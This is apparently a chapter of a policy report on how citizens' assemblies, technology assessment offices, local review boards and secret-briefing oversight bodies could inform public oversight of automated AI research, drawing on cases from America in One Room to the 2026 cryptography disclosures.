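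### Whether deliberation changes minds

The best-known controlled test is America in One Room. In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to spend a long weekend discussing the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without a briefing or discussion. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of a scale from 0 to 10, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most of each party leaned toward its own end.

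*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's positions hardly changed.

Ten months later the participants had moved back towards their old positions, and comparison with the control group showed no remaining effect on their policy views. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for public consultation, since the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That argument is reasonable for a decision that takes effect soon, but weaker for a trigger rule. Such a rule should have a review date, because it might first apply a year or two later,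 when the people who wrote it no longer agree with it.

Two later polls, which Stanford ran online with Meta, assigned people at random either to deliberate or only to answer the surveys. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed both. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls, who answered 44 questions of opinion. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether people changed places relative to each other, which an average can hide. They used Kendall's rank correlation,

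τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of people who stay in the same order from one survey to the next, and D is the number who swap. On the typical question τ was 0.327 among deliberators and 0.385 among controls. In other words, about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% without it.

This is a small difference, although it went the same way on 41 of the 44 questions. Goyal and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's d, of −1.83, which would usually mean an enormous effect. Here it shows only that the effect was consistent, because they divided the average difference by how much the difference varied between questions.

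There is less evidence about whether deliberation increases knowledge. Fishkin and colleagues recorded knowledge gains in America in One Room, and in the 2023 Meta poll the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among deliberators while staying near 8% among controls. However, people can form an opinion without understanding the subject. A panel on automated AI research should take a short factual test before and after deliberating, with questions such as why eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

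These results show that people will reconsider when they hear reasons, but none shows that deliberation makes judgements more accurate. Willingness to reconsider is most of what one can ask of a panel on a question of values, but a panel deciding a question of fact could change its mind thoughtfully and still be wrong.

### Group pressure, sponsors and briefings

Discussion can also drive people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together, and a review of 80 papers cited by Goyal and colleagues found increases and decreases in polarisation about equally often. The Meta polls also had mixed results. In the 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, deliberators' opinions spread further apart on 39% of questions, compared with only 3% for controls. In the 2023 poll, on generative AI, deliberators' opinions converged on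 91% of questions, often strongly.

Organisers try to prevent group polarisation by assigning people to small groups at random, so that few groups consist of people who already agree. Goyal and colleagues add that a wider spread of opinion may be healthy if it comes from people changing sides rather than everyone hardening their position.

Members of randomly assigned groups can still influence one another. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups in a 2021 US poll as opposed, neutral or supportive. Where the average statement was one step more supportive, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who hadn't spoken on the topic, the difference was 1.2 points. This isn't proof of influence, because the groups may have talked that way after members had already changed their minds. But statements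 with examples or anecdotes were associated with larger shifts, while statements with new ideas were not. On a technical subject, one vivid story about a rogue agent might therefore sway a group more than an unfamiliar fact. Organisers can at least check whether small groups with the same briefing reach opposite answers, in which case the panel has no settled view to report.

Sponsors are harder to deal with. The EPFL AI Center helped pay for the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI. The members then proposed secure funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients, and their view of AI became more favourable. EPFL's influence may not explain these results. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions, and 57% of respondents to the survey beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared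 with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence because they can't notice an argument that nobody presented. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the process itself changed members' views.

In the Stanford poll, outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. But Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subject as "complex questions the AI industry is considering while developing AI agents". A careful check can correct a slanted answer, but it won't add a question that the sponsors have no reason to ask, such as whether agents should do their makers' research. A developer should therefore not sponsor a panel on automated AI research, even if the briefing is fair.

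An assembly can also be too independent. Snohomish's executive branch kept county staff away from the assembly to protect it from influence, so members couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for. Several members objected, and KNKX reports that a councilmember who had sponsored the resolution would have liked staff to take part. AI companies' employees hold much of the relevant evidence, so a panel should call them as witnesses but give them no say over the agenda.

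Members of any panel depend heavily on what organisers tell them. In Snohomish, some members didn't know that the county already used AI to help emergency call operators decide what to ask until they saw it on a list handed out at the assembly. Members draw on the briefing in their discussions, so a gap in it can distort the outcome, even if briefings have little effect alone. Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls separated information from discussion, people who received only information barely changed their opinions.

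Organisers can measure how much the study materials affect a panel's views. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to halt or resume construction of two nuclear reactors, perhaps the closest precedent for asking citizens about a pause in AI research. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how the panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. Repeated surveys like these let organisers see which changes in opinion came before the discussions.

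The same paper tested a cheaper substitute for the panel by having language models simulate 498 of its members from their survey answers. The simulations reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Organizers usually have experts with opposing views check that a briefing is balanced. This works for immigration or health care, where each side knows the other's evidence. But if a company has shown none of the experts its internal results, they can all agree that a briefing is balanced without noticing what it leaves out.

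### From using AI to building it

No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll appears to have considered automated AI research. The projects listed in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern agents, generative AI and the use of AI against misinformation in Taiwan. Anthropic came somewhat closer in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But the participants were deciding how a finished model should behave, and the exercise didn't cover how much of the work of building the next model AI should do.

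The political theorist Landemore wants AI companies to use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people broader questions, including who should govern the technology. This would be fast, and the questions would cover how AI is developed as well as how it is used. But the companies would control the software that summarises the answers, and Landemore accepts that such software isn't neutral.

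The existing panels' views on human control are the easiest to apply to AI research. Swiss members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on its power to decide by itself. Snohomish's members wanted humans to make every final decision, and the people in the Stanford poll were more comfortable with agents that asked for approval. Panels with different sponsors, in three countries, therefore tended to favour human control. But none of them had to weigh it against the delay it would cause in AI research. A county employee might need only a few minutes to check a letter, but at OpenAI, where agents already put in more workdays of effort than people do, human approval of every step would undo much of the speed-up. The panels' views support a presumption in favour of human control, but a new panel would have to decide how much delay to accept for it.

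Similar process rules could govern automated AI research. Snohomish's proposed oversight board would include independent technical experts, residents and county employees, and one member of the assembly wanted it to classify every AI system by risk and plan the audits. A similar board for AI companies would need a legal right of access, whereas the county can open its own systems to a board whenever it likes.

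Personal experience carries over least to automated AI research. In the Swiss survey, 87% of respondents had used an AI tool, and Snohomish's members acted out a scene they could easily imagine, in which a machine answers a call for an ambulance. Hardly anyone outside the companies has seen an AI agent run experiments, so members judging that work would rely much more on witnesses to tell them what could go wrong.

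A first assembly on the subject would therefore do best with a question that needs little inside knowledge. One candidate is Bodkin and colleagues' proposed rule that work stops if the people responsible cannot explain it. Members could decide whether they want such a rule, how much delay they would accept for it and who should examine the staff.

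## What technology assessment panels add

Members of a citizens' assembly depend on what organisers and witnesses tell them, and they meet for only a few weekends. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects and policy options for legislators or the public, can investigate more thoroughly. Three designs divide the work differently between experts and non-experts. In the US, a professional staff studied each technology and left the choice to members of Congress. In Denmark, small groups of citizens questioned experts and wrote the reports themselves. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents did something similar for a city council that could stop the research.

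### Options for legislators

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it had little independent advice on technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history updated in 2020, quotes a senator's complaint that committees often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Legislators are in the same position when they have to ask AI developers whether automated AI research is safe.

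A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA. It appointed the director, decided which studies went ahead and reviewed the major ones before release. When all 12 voted, neither party could win without at least one vote from the other. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote.

For each major study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel of experts and stakeholders, who met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* explains that the office wanted a wide range of views and did not ask panel members to agree. OTA staff were responsible for the conclusions, so a company's representative could object to a finding but not block it.

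OTA gave legislators options instead of recommendations. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* recalls that only OTA's first assessment recommended a policy. Staff worked out the strengths and weaknesses of each option, and legislators decided which they preferred. The Congressional Research Service reports Richard Sclove's objection that this approach made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, because value judgements affect how analysts frame a study. That is true, but legislators can more easily notice a missing option than a mistaken calculation.

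### Missile defence with three chapters missing

In 1983 President Reagan proposed defences that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Congress later asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for classified and unclassified versions of a study of whether such a system could work and survive an attack. OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987. The public version, *SDI* (1988), came out the following May, after months of argument over what it could include.

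OTA and the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran the programme, had agreed on a complete unclassified text, but the Defense Department refused to release the last three chapters. Chapters 10 to 12 covered, in order, ways to get missiles past the defences without destroying the defences, attacks on the defences, and scenarios for such attacks. OTA printed these chapters' contents lists and summarised their main conclusions at the front of the report. OTA thought that adversaries would have learned nothing new from the missing text, and that withholding it "stifles rational public debate".

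Readers could still judge the software well, because that chapter appeared in full. The software would have to work the first time, in a war that nobody could rehearse realistically, whereas the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. Engineers also could not test every situation in advance, because the number of possible states multiplies with each added component. Ten components with 1,000 possible states each have 10^30 combined states. OTA concluded that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure, meaning a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, in its first battle.

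SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. A non-expert could weigh that reply against OTA's argument because the argument relied on general facts about software rather than secret designs. On survivability, readers learned that nuclear anti-satellite weapons posed a significant threat and that SDIO officials believed they could meet it, but the analysis behind OTA's view was in the missing chapters.

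One of the most useful findings was that SDIO and its contractors had made no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers had comparable systems in space. A legislator doesn't need a security clearance to insist on seeing such a study before voting for deployment.

OTA also explained when it would be rational to commit to the system's first stage before the later stages had proved feasible. Supporters would have to believe that engineers would solve the remaining problems, accept a defence that would weaken as Soviet weapons improved, or expect to persuade the Soviets to cut their missiles. Only the first is mainly a technical matter. This approach would suit automated AI research well, because assessors with access to a company's files could tell legislators which assumptions its plans depend on, even if they could not publish the evidence for each one.

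### Why Congress closed the office

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when a new Republican majority was shrinking the government. OTA's budget that year was $21.3 million. The main argument for closing it was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge, admitted it had done a good job but thought other agencies, the National Academies or private contractors could do the same work.

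Critics had also complained for years that OTA was slow. Full assessments took one to two years, and some came out after Congress had decided. Delays would be a bigger problem for AI. At METR's estimate of the current growth rate, time horizons would increase 32-fold during an 18-month study.

Others accused OTA of bias, largely over missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a think-tank paper from 1984, accused staff of trying to discredit the missile defence programme in an earlier study and of releasing highly classified information. Three analysts chosen by OTA's director to review the study commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Any office that assesses secret work on a divisive subject should expect such accusations, which outsiders will find hard to check.

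The evidence of OTA's influence is mostly testimony. The Congressional Research Service credits OTA's assessments with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and other subjects. A senator who oversaw OTA's budget in 1979 had heard that most of its studies went unused. Such statements can't establish how often a report changed a vote.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. GAO found it difficult to say anything definitive about the risks of generative AI in an April 2025 assessment, partly because private developers did not disclose some key technical information.

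The European Parliament's science and technology panel, known as STOA, commissions studies from a group of research institutes. The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands and the Institute of Technology Assessment in Austria do similar work at national level. All three cover AI, but none has a general right to inspect a developer's internal records.

OTA's board could have subpoenaed such records, and the law granting this power is still in force. To revive the office, Congress would only have to fund it and appoint a new board. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) warns that a revived office would face perceptions of bias and would have lost the original's networks of experts. For automated AI research, the subpoena power may justify reviving the office despite these problems. The law also allows the board to withhold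 trade secrets from the public, which would weaken a company's main excuse for refusing to hand over records.

### A lay panel that writes the report

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) consulted thousands of outsiders a year, but they were mostly experts and interest groups. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, gave ordinary citizens a much larger role through the consensus conferences it held from 1987.

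About 15 citizens met for two weekends to learn about a technology and write questions for experts. They also had a say in which experts to invite. At a three- or four-day public conference, the experts answered the questions and the citizens cross-examined them. The citizens then wrote a report, looking for conclusions they could all accept. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its judgements.

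The first conference was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Its panel opposed public funding for the genetic engineering of animals, and the Danish parliament left such projects out of its first biotechnology research programme. The panel's influence on that decision is uncertain because parliament may have had other reasons too.

This design is valuable mainly because the panel controls the questions, so a sponsor cannot easily keep an awkward one off the agenda. A panel on automated AI research could ask a company who has the authority to stop a training run, and if the company's witness declined to answer, the panel could record the refusal in its report. But a consensus conference has no power to demand documents, so the panel might learn little more. A panel of 15 is also more likely than an assembly of 40 to miss minority views. If its members are chosen at random, there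 is a 46% chance that none of them holds a view shared by one person in 20.

The Danish board eventually lost its state funding, as OTA had, and since 2012 it has continued as an independent foundation.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some worried that organisms containing this recombinant DNA might escape and cause disease. Cook recounts in *The Biology Business* that eleven prominent scientists asked in 1974 for a moratorium until there were guidelines to make the research safe. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal research agency, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976.

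The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, which set how secure a laboratory had to be. Biological containment had three levels and relied on strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not live outside the laboratory.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for P3 work, and some of its own biologists objected. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board, and later extended the moratorium by three months.

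Sullivan explained the choice of members in a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976). A panel of scientists would not do, because the dispute was among scientists and few of them had no preconceived view. Sullivan also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, since the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists the people Sullivan picked instead:

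- the city's health commissioner, who was to chair the board
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a university researcher in urban and environmental policy
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighbourhood committee

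The panel members were not typical residents. Sullivan chose them personally rather than by lot, and several had medical or technical training, though none worked on recombinant DNA. Their success is therefore only indirect evidence of what a randomly selected assembly could do.

The board had to answer only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire scientific consultants, request laboratory plans and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sullivan also asked both universities to send the city their committees' minutes and to let the health commissioner attend the meetings.

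According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. That is two and a half times as long as Snohomish County's assembly on AI spent on its whole task. Sullivan had allowed two months, but the board took more than four. Its members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

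The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, voted in favour after failing to get a ban, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several conditions to the federal guidelines:

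- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's biohazard committee had to include a community representative whom the city's health board approved.
- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that met at least the middle level of biological containment, EK2.
- Institutions had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check whether any had survived in laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses.
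- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every research proposal, visit laboratories and create a way for staff to report violations.
- Experiments that needed more protection than P3 and EK2 were illegal in the city.

The fine of $200 a day would have done little to deter Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory that broke the rules. The council also required the city's committee to approve an experiment even if the NIH had moved it to a lower containment level.

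The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both praised the board, The Harvard Crimson reported. Nearby Waltham passed a similar ordinance, and Somerville considered a stricter one that would have forbidden P3 work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*. Cambridge called the board back in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing, according to McKibben's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980). Cambridge Day credits the episode with the city's biotechnology boom. Companies had other reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT, but the rules evidently did not drive them away.

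It is harder to say whether the board judged the risk correctly. Many molecular biologists soon decided the original guidelines were too strict, and the NIH relaxed most of them in January 1980. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field at the time, thinks the debate exaggerated some dangers and missed others, such as bioterrorism, because it was almost entirely about accidents. The board's instructions also focused on containment, monitoring and accidents. A board on automated AI research with a similarly narrow remit might examine whether an AI agent could escape without asking what the company intended to do with it.

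### What automated AI research lacks

The board's opinion mattered because the council could refuse permission. A local ban could protect the people whom an accident would have harmed, because both they and the laboratories were in the city. A city can't protect its residents from automated AI research in this way, since a company can run its experiments in distant data centres and the city would still be exposed to models built elsewhere. National governments have more control, but they face a similar problem with foreign developers. Biologists in the 1970s also complained that research was flourishing in countries with looser rules, but Cambridge could disregard this because it only had to keep its own residents safe.

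The moratorium also kept the research from getting ahead of the board while it deliberated. An AI panel that took as long would be judging outdated models unless a government had first paused the work.

Open science also helped, because university biologists published their methods and the board could ask for laboratory plans and committee reports. AI developers publish some findings but can hold back the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Biology became less open as companies entered the field, and Cook describes their fear that disclosure would expose commercially valuable methods. A later ordinance elsewhere in Massachusetts addressed this fear by letting institutions remove trade secrets from the minutes they sent to the city, while keeping the full text on file for the city's committee to inspect. AI developers could do the same.

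Experts also disagree publicly about automated AI research, but they argue under worse conditions. When Harvard and MIT professors debated each other on the radio and in a church, each side could examine the other's evidence, and supporters of the disputed research brought council representatives into the laboratories. Outside forecasters who disagree about the speed of AI research can't check a developer's files to see who is right, and employees who know more may not be free to correct them.

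The biggest gap is the lack of a containment standard. The NIH had already defined the P3 and EK2 containment levels, so the board did not need to calculate the probability of an epidemic. It could ask whether the standard was strict enough, add conditions, and leave inspectors to check that laboratories complied. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, but it wrote the levels itself and judged its own compliance. A board of residents could already adopt Bodkin and colleagues' rule that staff must be able to explain their work, but it would have no inspector to check that a company's AI agents were contained, because certified assessors are still years away.

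## Oversight through secret briefings

The Cambridge board could tell residents nearly everything it learned, but when government programmes are secret, the public has to rely on a few insiders who see some of the evidence and are not allowed to repeat it. Governments have set up this kind of oversight in several ways, and some have worked much better than others. Developers' evidence about automated AI research is also mostly secret, so anyone designing oversight for it can learn from these arrangements.

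### Four models

US law normally requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress informed. For especially sensitive covert actions, the president may tell only eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight: the two parties' leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They usually attend briefings without staff, hear what officials choose to present, and can't discuss it with colleagues.

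The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests for intelligence surveillance. For decades it heard almost only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, called amici, and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. In 2018 amici argued that the FBI should record its reasons for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court found the FBI's procedures inadequate, and the FBI changed them after the government lost an appeal in 2019.

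British special advocates are barristers with security clearance. Each acts for one person, such as a terrorism suspect fighting deportation, when the government relies on evidence that neither the suspect nor the suspect's own lawyers may see. The advocate can talk freely to the suspect before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission, even to ask whether the suspect attended a meeting mentioned in the evidence.

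In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced this problem in cases about control orders, which restricted suspects' movements without a trial. It ruled that the government had to tell suspects enough about its case for them to instruct their advocates effectively. If the government refused, it could not rely on the secret evidence.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counterterrorism programmes. No more than three of its five members may come from one party. It can read agencies' classified records and interview their officials. It reports to the government and must publish as much as secrecy allows. But it is easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

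| | Gang of Eight | Court amici | Special advocates | Oversight board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Eight senior legislators, sometimes only four | Cleared lawyers and technical experts whom the court chooses | Cleared barristers whom the government's law officers appoint | Five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, plus staff |
| Whom they may consult | Usually nobody, not even staff | Other amici, if the court agrees | Hardly anyone after reading the secret evidence | Their own cleared staff, and outside experts at public hearings |
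| Which documents they see | Those that officials bring | Case papers that the court considers relevant | The secret evidence, and they can argue for more | Any relevant agency record |
| What they may publish | Nothing | Nothing themselves, but the government must release significant rulings, often with redactions | Nothing themselves, but the court can give a public judgment that leaves out the secrets | Findings and recommendations, without classified details |
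| Whether they can stop anything | No, though they can object or try to cut funding | No, but the court can refuse the request | No, but the court can rule against the government | No |

None of these insiders can halt a programme alone. Amici and special advocates come closest, because they argue before a judge who can rule against the government. But they take part only when there is a court case, and a company does not normally have to go to court to run experiments in its own data centre.

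### Senator Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor some of Americans' international communications without a court order. John D. Rockefeller IV, a Democrat, became the senior minority member of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that officials did not brief him on the programme until 17 July 2003.

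Only four legislators took part, fewer than the full Gang of Eight. The same day, Rockefeller wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. The letter, later reproduced by the press watchdog Media Matters (2006), contains little about whether the surveillance was right or wrong, because Rockefeller's complaint was that he could not tell. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and because he could not consult staff or a lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

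According to Talking Points Memo, Rockefeller could not discuss the programme even with other senators on the intelligence committee. Emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008) notes that Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, also had difficulty with the ban on consulting aides.

The briefing made Rockefeller suspicious of the programme because it reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, which Congress was then trying to stop. But he needed more information and independent advice to judge whether the comparison was fair. He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record of his objection. The journalist James Risen, whom EFF quotes, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

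Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after The New York Times had revealed the programme. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee and had attended the briefing, was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. Roberts also argued that a senator has considerable power over the executive branch and that Rockefeller could have used it.

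Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked for more briefings or opposed the programme's funding. But to cut the funding, he would have had to persuade colleagues, and he couldn't tell them what the money was for. The Senate also has a procedure for publishing secrets against the president's wishes, but it starts with a vote of the intelligence committee, and most of the committee's members were not allowed to know about the programme.

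The two senators also disagreed about what a briefing meant. In a statement that Progress Pond reposted, Rockefeller said that the administration had never given briefed members a chance "to either approve or disapprove" the programme. Officials could still tell the public that congressional leaders had known about it. Outsiders who accept a secret briefing from an AI company also risk seeming to endorse what they hear, so they should state in writing beforehand that attending does not imply approval.

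Expert advice would probably have made a difference. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers with full access concluded that part of the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. Several senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme. The lawyers had found a specific legal defect in activities that worried Rockefeller only in general terms.

Congress was slow to get documents even after the programme became public. The Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the vice president's office in June 2007. Cheney's counsel answered by letter in August (Coffin, 2007), more than four years after Rockefeller had first asked for more information.

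### The 2014 report on telephone records

The oversight board's best-known report concerns the NSA's daily collection of records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records included the numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years and searched them for people in contact with suspected terrorists. The collection began in 2001 as part of the same presidential programme that worried Rockefeller, and came under the surveillance court's supervision in 2006.

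In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed a secret NSA surveillance program. Officials defended it by saying that NSA surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases. Citizens could not check this because the details of the cases were secret.

The board was able to check the claim by reading classified case material, questioning officials, and holding public sessions where lawyers, technologists and former judges debated the programme. It found that only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records. It also distinguished the ways such records might help, from uncovering an unknown plot to confirming what investigators already knew, and asked which had happened.

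In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end.

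This finding was unusually useful to non-experts because they could understand that the main argument for the programme was weak without knowing the suspects' names or how the NSA searched its databases. They could then decide whether a small benefit justified collecting everybody's records. They could also read the dissents of two members who thought the majority had measured usefulness too narrowly, because the records could also help investigators establish that a foreign plot had no American contacts. That dispute is partly about what counts as a benefit, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

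Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board deserves only some of the credit, because a separate group of presidential advisers had reached a similar view in December 2013, a federal appeals court had ruled against the programme in May 2015, and the law behind it was about to expire.

### Why the board could do what Rockefeller could not

Unlike Rockefeller, the board had its own lawyers and analysts, who could test what officials told it. It could also ask for records, whereas he had to rely on a presentation. When officials cited 54 successes, the board could examine the cases and find that most were irrelevant.

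The board also had a well-defined question. Insiders could establish from the files whether these records had changed the outcome of an investigation, whereas whether mass surveillance is acceptable depends on values. The answer was general enough to publish without revealing how the NSA worked. Someone commissioning a secret review of automated AI research should look for questions like this. "Has a person ever overruled the AI's choice of experiment, and what happened next?" would be better than "Is the company's research safe?"

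Access and advice are not enough without the right to publish. Senator Ron Wyden sat on the intelligence committee, had a cleared aide and knew about the telephone records years before Snowden revealed them. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. Few people outside Congress could act on such a warning. The board, by contrast, could state its conclusion and give reasons.

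However, the two reviews differed in more than their design. The board began its work after Snowden had made the programme public, so it could discuss it openly, while Rockefeller was dealing with a programme whose existence was secret. The report therefore shows that a well-equipped body can assess a known programme without publishing its secrets. It does not show that the body would have discovered the programme or been able to warn the public about it.

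### The cryptography warnings of 2026

A more recent case involves AI companies themselves. Much of the encryption that protects websites, messages and bank payments relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

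The NSA told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies urged everyone else to upgrade too, according to Sabin and Olson (2026) in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

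VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, states that all three companies paused. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's research had stopped in November. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned neither the request nor a pause in their joint statement.

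This secrecy worked better for some of the decisions outsiders had to make than for others. Most organisations could easily decide whether to upgrade to post-quantum cryptography. They would need it eventually, and the warning made waiting riskier whichever algorithm was weak. They could also see that Anthropic and OpenAI had brought forward their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is stronger evidence than a warning alone, because upgrading early is expensive.

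Deciding what to upgrade first was much harder. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Soghoian (2026) complained that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, had not named any affected algorithms. He understood that those who knew more were sworn to secrecy, but feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

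People tried to work out the secret instead. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", in the specialist sense. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts stressed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

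If Valsorda was right, foreign codebreakers could have drawn the same conclusion from the same guidance. Withholding the algorithm's name would then have done little to stop them and left ordinary administrators guessing. The government could have asked a few independent cryptographers to assess whether naming it would help attackers more than defenders and publish their answer.

Instead, the public got assurances from people who had attended briefings. Robinson reported in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed there had been a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but could not give all the details. Prince was in much the same position as Wyden in 2011, but his warning was more useful because it came with something people could do.

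Outsiders had the least evidence for judging the pause itself. The NSA has an interest in the result because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian points out that only people with classified access can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, and argues that decisions to keep such weaknesses secret should involve people outside the intelligence agencies. According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant codebreaking result, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work.

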